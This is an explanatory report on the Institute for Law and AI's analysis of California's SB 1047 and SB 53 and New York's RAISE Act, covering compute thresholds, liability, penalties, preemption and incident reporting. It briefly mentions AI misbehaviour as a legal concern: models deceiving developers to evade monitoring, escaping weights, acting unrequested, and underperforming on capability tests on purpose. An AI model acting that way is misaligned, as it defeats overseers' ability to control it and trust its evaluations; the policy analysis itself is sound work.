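# LawAI's legal analysis of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

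## LawAI and the three bills

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) is a legal research organisation with hubs in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. In 2024 and 2025, several of its staff and affiliates commented on three state bills about frontier models, the legal category for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The California bills are SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and SB 53, which is now in force. The New York bill is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature rewrote a few months later. All three identify frontier models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Each sets its compute threshold, the amount above which legal duties begin, at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

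### The authors

According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the organisation helps policymakers, regulators, think tanks and industry craft laws and policies, and has no tie to any political party. Its director, Christoph Winter, teaches law and AI at the University of Cambridge. Mackenzie Arnold, Managing Director of US Law & Policy, works on administrative law, agency decision-making and liability, according to his staff page, LawAI's *Mackenzie Arnold*. Charlie Bullock is Senior Policy Director on the same team. His page, LawAI's *Charlie Bullock*, lists research on whistleblower protection and on whether federal law overrides state AI laws. The other two authors are Gabriel Weil, who writes on tort law (the law of compensation for injuries), and Sarah Bernardo.

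All four contributed to *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), which LawAI introduced as the work of its staff. Weil and Arnold wrote the part on liability and insurance, Bullock and Arnold the part on whistleblowers, and Arnold and Bernardo the part on which models a law should cover. Each part carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and do not reflect LawAI's views. An earlier essay, *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), which the legal publication Lawfare ran first, has no such notice. But Weil argues in the first person, so it is safer to read the essay as his position than as the institute's.

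### From the veto to the amended RAISE Act

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it a day later, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a joint working group for a policy framework. The group released a draft, on which the LawAI authors commented, on 18 March 2025 and a final report in June. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, which describes SB 53 as the weaker sequel to SB 1047, the final report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities. Newsom approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, subject to "chapter amendments" that the legislature would formally adopt in the new year. Future of Privacy Forum's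 *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* traces what they changed. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

### What the four texts require

The comparison needs four columns because RAISE exists in two quite different versions. The SB 1047 figures come from the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and from the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The SB 53 text is AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The RAISE columns follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) for the earlier version and its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* for the amended law. The amended law's daily fine comes from Morrison Foerster's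 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and its starting date comes from BillTrack50.

| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 as enacted (2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, cost and revenue thresholds | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute cost | Over 10^26 FLOP; extra duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute cost; developer's total compute spending on frontier models over $100 million | Same as SB 53 |
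| Distilled or modified models | Fine-tuning with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at over $10 million, makes a new covered model; duties also reach several kinds of copy; no distillation clause | Developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes count towards the FLOP total; no distillation clause | Model distilled from a frontier model counts if its compute cost exceeds $5 million | Same as SB 53 |
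| Harm threshold | Mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct; comparably grave harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Reasonable care; safety protocol; shutdown capability; yearly outside audit; no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework; transparency reports; whistleblower protection | Safety protocol; safeguards; no deployment at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework; transparency reports; ownership and contact filings |
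| Incident-reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages in addition | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for missing filings |
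| Private lawsuits | No general right; employees could seek injunctions | None for penalties; covered employees can sue over retaliation | None under the act | None under the act |
| Date in force | Never | 1 January 2026 | Ninetieth day after becoming law; since replaced | 1 January 2027 |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the four. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down promptly and had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The bill barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." It also would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

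Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer must write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it violates the act if it departs from that framework. The framework must address ten topics, including cybersecurity, outside assessment and the risks of using a model inside the company, but the act does not set a level of safety that models must reach or ban the release of any model. Smaller companies that cross the compute threshold still have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers, which are those above the revenue threshold. The amended RAISE Act has the same gap. The revenue threshold is an example of a developer-level threshold, which applies to the company instead of the model.

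New York's bill began closer to SB 1047. The June 2025 text banned deployment that posed an unreasonable risk. It also had a clause, found in none of the others, on knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, so that the smaller one gains similar abilities. The amendment replaced the whole article with most of SB 53's structure. The Future of Privacy Forum regards the loss of the deployment ban as perhaps the most significant change, though its account treats the June version's $100 million spending test as annual when the bill made it cumulative. New York's remaining differences are mostly administrative. Large developers must file ownership details and contacts with the state and pay towards the cost of oversight. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it has no whistleblower provisions.

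The bills differ more over what counts as an incident than over the deadlines in the table. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) whenever the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The June version of RAISE took the same approach. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, unless the event falls under another heading. One such heading requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

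The bills also differ in how they would keep their thresholds current. SB 1047 required a state agency to revise its compute thresholds by regulation before 2027 and every year afterward. This provision is in the bill that both chambers passed, although Arnold and Bernardo mistakenly wrote in April 2025 that the final draft included no updating except an adjustment for inflation. SB 53 is weaker on this point. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend new definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. New York's new office will also recommend changes to the statute, and it has rulemaking power that, according to Morrison Foerster, extends to additional reporting and publication requirements.

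### Fault, penalties and preemption

Most disputes over AI harm would fall under ordinary tort law, with or without these statutes. The usual standard is negligence, which requires an injured person to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Strict liability removes the first requirement, so the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. If a developer ran every test known at the time, then released a model that caused a disaster in a way nobody had foreseen, the victims would probably lose a negligence case. They would recover under strict liability, provided they could trace the harm to the model. Weil favours strict liability for frontier models, mainly because nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe.

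SB 1047 kept the reasonable care standard. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and the rigour of the developer's work on risk. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have been evidence of reasonable care but would not have settled the question. Making a good protocol conclusive would have created a safe harbor, which shields a company from liability once it meets stated conditions. None of the four texts offers a safe harbor against tort claims. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated, but only to meet the incident-reporting duty.

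Compensatory damages cover a victim's loss, punitive damages are added to punish or deter, and civil penalties go to the state. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek all three, though its percentage-based civil penalties applied only where a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that barely met the $100 million cost threshold, those penalties would have been capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, the same amounts that the June version of RAISE set as fixed caps. For a billion-dollar training run, the caps would have been ten times as high. SB 53 and both versions of RAISE provide for civil penalties and leave damages to existing law.

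The US Constitution determines whether a state may impose such rules. It makes federal law supreme, so a valid act of Congress displaces a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts sometimes infer it where Congress has not stated it, for instance when nobody could obey both laws at once. SB 53 similarly overrides any rule that a California city or county adopts on or after 1 January 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

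Under the dormant commerce clause, courts can strike down some state laws that burden interstate trade, even if Congress has not legislated on the subject. Courts infer this doctrine from the Constitution's grant of power over interstate trade to Congress. The RAISE Act's limit to models with a connection to New York is relevant to the doctrine, and SB 53 has no equivalent clause. State AI laws also face pressure from the president, who issued an executive order against them in December 2025.

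### What LawAI has published on each bill

LawAI's published work covers the bills unevenly. Its work on SB 1047 is mostly about liability, and the main text is Weil's essay of May 2024, three months before the bill passed. The draft he analyzed covered models expected to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP, even if they were trained with less compute. It also had a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. The final bill omits both provisions and adds a $100 million cost test. Some of Weil's objections therefore concern wording that the legislature later dropped.

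The broadest material on SB 53 is the set of comments from April 2025, more than five months before the bill became law. The comments address the working group's draft report and mention SB 53 only as a pending example of whistleblower legislation. Two later texts deal with what California enacted. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* examines who may report, what they may report, through which channels and with what remedies. LawAI also lists among Bullock's publications an October 2026 commentary recommending amendments to California's incident-reporting provisions.

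LawAI's work relates to the RAISE Act mostly through preemption. Bullock's recent publications include a December 2025 piece on legal obstacles to carrying out the executive order and a July 2026 piece on a proposed federal statute, the Great American AI Act. Both are about how far the federal government can restrain the states, and New York's law depends on the answer as much as California's does.

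## SB 1047: liability, penalties and incident reporting

### The bill Weil read

In the spring of 2024, SB 1047 gave developers two ways to comply. A developer could claim the limited duty exemption by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities were those that would make disasters much like the final bill's critical harms far easier to cause. A developer that could not rule them out had to adopt safeguards instead. These already included the shutdown capability and the written safety protocol, which at this stage had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The developer also had to follow federal guidance and industry best practice, and could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained.

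Weil supported the bill and called its rules reasonable, but he objected that a developer would be liable only if it failed to take the precautions the statute listed, when nobody knew which precautions were enough. For example, the April text excused a developer that claimed an exemption by good-faith error, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked foreseeable risks, and a risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, a government body or a recognised testing organisation had already identified it. So a developer whose model turned out to have a danger nobody had yet described would have had a good defence.

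Weil saw a similar weakness in the safeguards. He expected the state to find it "extraordinarily difficult" to prove that a protocol fell short of reasonable assurance if nobody had thought of a better one at the time. He feared that companies would ask which steps would keep the Attorney General from proving a breach, rather than what would make their systems safe.

### Strict liability and the two-part test

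Weil would have kept the bill's rules and added strict liability, at least for harms that stem from the inherent danger of building systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour. Weil reasons that a company will take more risk if the victims of a disaster bear its cost than if the company does, and that developers understand the risks of their models better than anyone else.

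His legal basis was the tort doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers blasting, crop dusting and hazardous waste disposal. He took the test from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care ...", and it must not be "one of common usage".

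Frontier training fairly easily meets the condition that the activity not be in common usage. When Weil wrote, no company had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, and few can afford to do so now. A defendant could argue that the relevant activity is supplying a popular online service, which looks much more ordinary.

The danger condition is harder to meet. Weil thought it hard to deny that the condition covers systems that could plausibly cause more than $500 million in damage and that nobody knows how to make safe. His argument is strongest for a model that causes harm on its own. If a terrorist uses a model to build a weapon, at least one actor has plainly not exercised reasonable care, so the case fits the wording less well. A cyberattack might also cause large financial losses without the physical harm that the test requires. And "foreseeable" would have to mean that some kind of catastrophe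 was foreseeable, since Weil wanted liability even where nobody could have foreseen the specific capability.

Weil conceded that courts may be reluctant to treat any part of software development as abnormally dangerous. A legislature can avoid that problem by writing strict liability into a statute, and he urged California to do so.

### Three amendments

Even strict liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In an invented example, a developer with $10 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion). But the victims cannot collect more than the company owns, so its expected liability is only $10 million (0.001 × $10 billion). A safety measure that removed the whole risk would be worth $1 billion to society, but a developer that considered only its own liability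 would pay no more than $10 million for it.

Mandatory insurance would narrow this gap. Weil wanted developers outside the exemption to carry insurance that increased with the hazardous capabilities of their systems, and a state agency would set the minimum. If insurers in the illustration sold the developer an accurately priced $40 billion policy, the developer would pay about $40 million in premiums on top of its $10 million expected liability. The total is five times as much as before but still only 5% of the expected harm. Weil also saw a benefit in insurers' caution, because a reckless developer would have to persuade an insurance company to cover it before it could deploy a potentially hazardous system.

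Punitive damages are meant to deal with the uninsurable part of the risk. Since nobody could collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe, Weil would make developers pay earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests a catastrophe was reasonably likely. In the earlier example of the developer without insurance, the gap between expected harm and expected liability is $990 million. If its model also had a 1-in-5 chance of a near miss that caused $20 million in damage and exposed the same flaw, a punitive award of $4.95 billion after the near miss would close the gap, because a 1-in-5 chance of paying that award has an expected cost of $990 million. The developer could afford the award, so it would have reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the risk.

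The same figures show the method's limits. If the chance of a near miss were below about 1 in 10, the necessary award would exceed the company's $10 billion. The award is also almost 250 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court wrote in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few awards beyond a single-digit ratio will satisfy due process. The Court has also let judges weigh the harm the conduct was likely to cause, but a catastrophe with a 1-in-1,000 chance is unlikely. The April text allowed punitive damages without specifying when courts should award them or how large they should be. Weil wanted the bill to base them on the size of the uninsurable risk.

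Weil's remaining amendment concerned civil penalties, which the April text capped at a percentage of the model's non-labour development cost. Cost is easy to calculate, but Weil argued that it may be only weakly correlated with risk, so a dangerous model that cost little to develop would have a low cap. He wanted to base the penalty on some measure of risk instead. But a year later, Weil and Arnold wrote that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can feasibly measure the risk in advance. A penalty for a violation that has not yet caused harm would require much the same measurement, whereas courts calculating punitive damages would at least have evidence from a near miss.

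### What the legislature changed

The final bill contained none of the three amendments, although it dropped several provisions that Weil had criticised. In June 2024, an Assembly committee proposed deleting the limited duty exemption, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the rule on good-faith errors was deleted along with it. The final bill also dropped the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and restricted only use and release. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which moved it closer to ordinary negligence.

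The legislature took nearly the opposite approach from Weil on punitive damages. AGORA's copy of the final text allowed them under an existing section of California's Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. A careful developer whose model nearly caused a catastrophe would not have had to pay punitive damages. The final bill also based civil penalties on the cost of computing power alone and added the requirement of harm or an imminent threat.

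Even so, they were far larger than anything now in force. For a model with $500 million in compute costs, the maximum fines are:

| Law | First violation | Later violation | First fine as a share of compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $50 million | $150 million | 10% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
| RAISE as amended | $1 million | $3 million | 0.2% |

SB 53's maximum penalty also started higher, at $10 million, but the California Legislature cut it to $1 million by amendment, and the cap does not rise for repeat violations, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). A developer would need to commit fifty separate violations of SB 53 to face the same maximum penalty as for a first violation of SB 1047.

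The table overstates the difference in one respect, because SB 53's fine does not depend on harm. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), it applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited statement, or departs from its own safety framework. A developer that ignored its framework without endangering anyone could owe $1 million under SB 53, but SB 1047's percentage fines would not have applied. SB 53's fine also varies with the severity of the violation, which is a little closer to what Weil wanted, although it is capped at $1 million.

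### Liability after the veto

By April 2025, California's working group was considering insurance, transparency and outside assessment as ways to govern frontier AI. Weil and Arnold argued in comments on its draft report that these tools depend on liability. They defended liability in general and did not ask the group to choose strict liability over negligence.

The draft suggested that incentives to buy insurance could make companies bear the costs they impose on society. Weil and Arnold replied that a company that does not expect to be liable has no reason to insure against harm to other people. Making insurance compulsory would not solve this, because a liability insurer pays only when its customer owes money. If gaps in the law, safe harbors, federal preemption or weak enforcement keep developers from paying, premiums stop reflecting the risk. The same reasoning applies to Weil's 2024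 proposal and explains why he paired the insurance mandate with strict liability.

The working group's draft drew a comparison with climate change, saying that third-party risk assessment could have realigned the incentives of fossil fuel companies. Weil and Arnold answered that the science has been reasonably clear for decades without having that effect, because companies and their customers still do not pay for the damage that emissions cause. A carbon price would make them pay, and Weil and Arnold think liability does the same for AI. They think transparency helps mainly by preparing for later steps, such as better regulation, contracts that allocate risk, or lawsuits after an accident.

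Weil and Arnold also warned against safe harbors, which several commentators had proposed to shield developers from tort claims in return for transparency and outside evaluation. They accepted that a developer could use such measures as evidence of reasonable care, which is how SB 1047 would have treated a good safety protocol. But they argued that a full shield would be historically unusual in return for such light duties, and would greatly weaken the incentive to take any precaution the law does not expressly require. Their argument depends on uncertainty about which measures work. If regulators knew, a safe harbor for companies that adopted those measures would be much less risky.

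Uncertainty is also their main reason for preferring liability to detailed rules. Rules impose costs immediately, so they need broad agreement that the danger is real, and lawmakers must choose precautions before best practices exist. Liability costs a developer little if it believes its model is safe and is right. If the model does cause harm, a court decides afterwards, with more facts, how much the developer must pay based on that harm. This works only if the company survives to pay, which is why uninsurable risk matters so much to Weil.

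### Innovation, open weights and causation

Weil thought the strongest argument against strict liability was that it might deter innovation. He replied that developers would pay only for harm they cause, so building a model should remain profitable if its social value exceeds its social cost. But this assumes that the developer captures enough of that value. If most of a model's benefit goes to its users and to other companies, a developer that bears every cost may abandon a project that would have been good for society. Weil's reply is more convincing for projects whose expected harm is very large, since few benefits could outweigh that harm.

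Critics of the bill raised a related worry about competition. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, says that the trade group Chamber of Progress argued the bill would entrench the largest developers. It also says that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the duties would apply only to a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. An insurance mandate would probably strengthen the critics' point, because established companies can buy insurance more easily than new ones.

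Weil and Arnold thought excessive litigation was least likely where the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as with extreme harms. They would also let developers, customers and intermediaries divide liability among themselves by contract, except liability for harm to outsiders, who have no contract to negotiate. SB 1047 was less flexible, since its final text voided any contract that shifted liability for a violation of the act to people in exchange for using the developer's products.

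Publishing a model's weights raises a harder problem, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or control what people do with it. Weil admitted that the April text might substantially inhibit open-source development, but he thought the danger justified this. In his view, developers should restrict access to a model unless they are confident that it can't cause enormous damage. He added that it makes little sense for the United States to fund AI heavily in order to compete with China and then give China its most powerful models. The Assembly committee reassured open-source users that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. This addresses the fear of a built-in kill switch, but liability remains a concern because, under strict liability, a developer could remain responsible for copies that strangers had modified years earlier.

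Weil and Arnold offer the least support on causation, which a victim must prove even under strict liability. They expected that harm could generally be traced to a particular AI system, unlike climate damage, to which many emitters contribute. But they gave no examples, and someone planning an attack may consult several models or use a modified copy. SB 1047 addressed part of the problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care that their models' actions, and any resulting critical harm, could be accurately attributed to them. Under the original RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS, a developer would have been responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm. The foreseeability requirement would have brought back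 much of the difficulty that Weil wanted strict liability to remove.

### The 72-hour reporting duty

*Balancing Safety and Privacy*, by LawAI's de Mello Barreto (2025), examined SB 1047's incident-reporting duty as a way to catch people who misuse AI. A company can ban a dangerous user, but that user can switch to a competitor's model. Central reporting would let other developers learn of the threat.

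The legal difficulty is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a private company that searches its own systems, unless the government has encouraged or taken part in the search so much that courts treat it as the government's own. De Mello Barreto uses the federal law on child sexual abuse material as a model. Online services must report any such material they detect but have no duty to look for it, and federal appeals courts have upheld the law for that reason. In United States v. Rosenow, the Ninth Circuit wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies remain free not to search. SB 1047's reporting clause had the same structure, so it would probably have survived a similar challenge.

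Most of the incidents listed in the final bill, such as stolen weights, failed safety controls and a model acting without a user's request, would not have involved users' conversations. The Fourth Amendment question arises mainly for the unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm. Even in that case, the comparison covers only the reporting clause. The bill separately required developers to take reasonable care to put safeguards against critical harm in place, and some might have scanned conversations to comply. A criminal defendant could then have argued that the state had in effect required the search.

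The reporting duty covers only what a company discovers, which protects the duty in court but weakens it in practice, because a company may prefer not to discover much. De Mello Barreto compares this with encrypted messaging. Meta reports abuse material it finds on public Facebook feeds, but WhatsApp's default encryption prevents it from detecting such material there. AI companies could likewise limit what they can detect by running models on users' devices or developing ways to compute on encrypted data. SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have started running when the developer learned of an incident or of facts supporting a reasonable belief in one, so a developer that did not monitor its users might never have triggered it. The bill's reasonable care standard offered a partial remedy, since a court would have considered how rigorously the developer investigated its model's risks.

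De Mello Barreto suggests record-keeping as an alternative. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records of their customers and transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government could not obtain the records without legal process. But conversations with an AI system can reveal far more than bank records, and in Carpenter v. United States (2018) the Court gave stronger protection to mobile phone location data. A law that made developers store every conversation might therefore be struck down. De Mello Barreto thinks a narrower law would be more likely to survive, for example if automated systems flagged only attempts at catastrophic misuse, companies deleted other data after a fixed period, and police could not use what they received for other purposes.

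## SB 53: which models are covered and who may report a danger

### The veto and the working group

Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size and cost instead of risk. Newsom (2024) warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. He also thought it covered too much, because its strict standards would have applied to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that a state law might be justified if Congress did not act, but he wanted the law to rest on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

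His point about small models has some support. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that LawAI republished, describes a drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn, which researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it found tens of thousands, including new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic as known chemical weapons. Such tools can need far less compute than a frontier model.

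An early version of SB 1047 covered models that could match a 2024 frontier model's performance with less compute. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper written soon after the veto, the Assembly replaced that clause with the $100 million cost test after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. Because the clause compared general performance, it would have covered cheaper general-purpose models but still missed MegaSyn.

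After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In its final report, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the group advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already pose. It also agreed with earlier researchers that no single threshold could suit every policy.

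### Four tests of a definition

A law could define frontier models directly by the risk they pose. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that such a law could leave out capable models that had proved safe. But risk is even harder to measure than capability, and the methods for testing it are new. Newsom wanted the law to consider the setting in which people use a model, but that is usually not enough on its own to judge the risk. Another option follows the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a chemical counts as new until it appears on a federal list. Models would likewise leave the frontier category once regulators understood them, though someone would have to decide when that had happened.

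Arnold and Bernardo (2025) commented on the working group's draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. They preferred a definition based on compute for now, combined with other measures. They proposed four tests for any definition: whether it tracks the risk, whether it resists circumvention, whether companies can tell if it applies to them, and whether it stays accurate or is easy to update. Arnold and Bernardo applied the tests mainly to compute, and the table also applies them to capability evaluations, which measure what a finished model can do, and to revenue, which SB 53 later adopted.

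| Test | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Fairly well for general-purpose models, poorly for specialised ones | More closely than compute | Weakly; mostly shows who can afford to comply |
| Resists circumvention | Hard to cut without weakening the model, except through distillation or heavier computation in use | Developers can train for the test or underperform on purpose | Misses a new company with a powerful model and few sales |
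| Clear | Developers can estimate it before training | Unknown until after training; no standard method | Known from the previous year's accounts |
| Flexible | A fixed number ages quickly | Adapts better to new techniques | Does not respond to technical change |

Compute also indicates which models are most likely to surprise their developers. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues in response that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a driverless car crashes.

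Capability evaluations are a poor first filter because a developer that discovers a danger after training has already missed the chance to protect the model during training. The results also depend on how the tester words the questions and on whether the training data included the test material, and a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks the ability. Arnold and Bernardo therefore wanted to use compute to identify the models that deserve attention and capability evaluations to show which of them are risky.

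If a law requires evaluations only above the compute threshold, a dangerous small model may never be tested. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, but it also lets the European Commission designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are equivalent. This goes further towards meeting Newsom's objection, although it too covers only general-purpose models.

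Arnold and Bernardo preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones because they thought compute came closest to a clear, measurable and verifiable standard that correlates with the risk. The working group's final report reached a similar conclusion. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model, and it warned that a test based on company size could also catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

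### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Arnold and Bernardo warned mainly that any fixed threshold will eventually cover the wrong models. It may cover too many as computing gets cheaper. Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted more than 200 several years later. It may also cover too few as training becomes more efficient. The article cites an estimate that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate has held in the 27 months since the veto, a developer could now match a 10^26 FLOP model from September 2024 with about 1.25×10^25 FLOP, one-eighth of the threshold.

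The article reported that no known model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, which it put at roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023. Measured from GPT-4, that would be about 2×10^27 FLOP, or twenty times the threshold. It is difficult to count exactly how many models exceed the threshold because SB 53 does not require developers to state in their transparency reports how much compute they used.

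Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Some techniques add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute while using only a small fraction of that compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5×10^25 FLOP and spends another 10^24 FLOP on such a technique. SB 53 counts the extra training, but the total is only 5.1×10^25 FLOP, well under the threshold, even though the model may perform like one trained with 2.5×10^26 FLOP.

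Inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a request, creates a similar problem. A model that uses more of it per answer can match one that had more training. Arnold and Bernardo replied that for any amount of inference compute, the model with more training still tends to do better. Training compute therefore remains useful for ranking models, but 10^26 FLOP does not correspond to a stable level of ability.

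In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Raising a threshold may therefore not be enough, and the working group urged lawmakers in its final report to allow for changing the metric as well.

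Arnold and Bernardo expected objections that companies could not plan around updates, that an agency might extend the law far beyond its purpose, and that state agencies lack expertise. In response, they proposed reviews at fixed intervals, a purpose clause limiting what an update may cover, and a competent updater with enough data, money and expert advice. The purpose clause might, for example, confine updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. They also suggested exempting models that had caused no trouble after months of use.

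They mistakenly cited SB 1047 as a bill with no mechanism for updating its definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* had made a narrower criticism, that a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the $100 million cost threshold, and a model had to exceed both to be covered. As computing became cheaper, powerful models could have fallen below the cost threshold, and only the legislature could have changed it to cover them again.

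### SB 53's definition

SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised and added a test of company size. It also covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data, produce general output and have many possible uses. This excludes a specialised chemistry model, however much compute was used to train it. SB 1047 had no such condition. The difference is small in practice because few specialised models come near 10^26 FLOP, but SB 53 still does not cover the small, specialised models that Newsom mentioned in his veto. The legislature acknowledged part of the problem in the act's findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law. SB 53 addresses Newsom's complaint about excessive standards mainly by imposing lighter duties.

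In early July 2025, SB 53 still defined a large developer by compute alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed adding a $100 million revenue test to spare start-ups, and the September amendments raised the figure to $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected, citing the working group's warning about developer-level thresholds.

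That warning only partly applies. Revenue matters under SB 53 only if a company has also crossed the compute threshold, so a large retailer experimenting with AI is not covered. Smaller frontier developers still have some basic duties, similar to the tiered requirements that Arnold and Bernardo recommended. But a start-up could raise billions of dollars, train one of the world's most capable models and still not have to publish a safety framework, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. Revenue is a poor measure of whether a model needs a safety plan, though it is a reasonable way to decide which companies can afford more paperwork.

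SB 53 partly follows the advice to pair compute with capability tests. A large developer's framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does in response. The company sets the capability thresholds itself and doesn't need a regulator to approve them.

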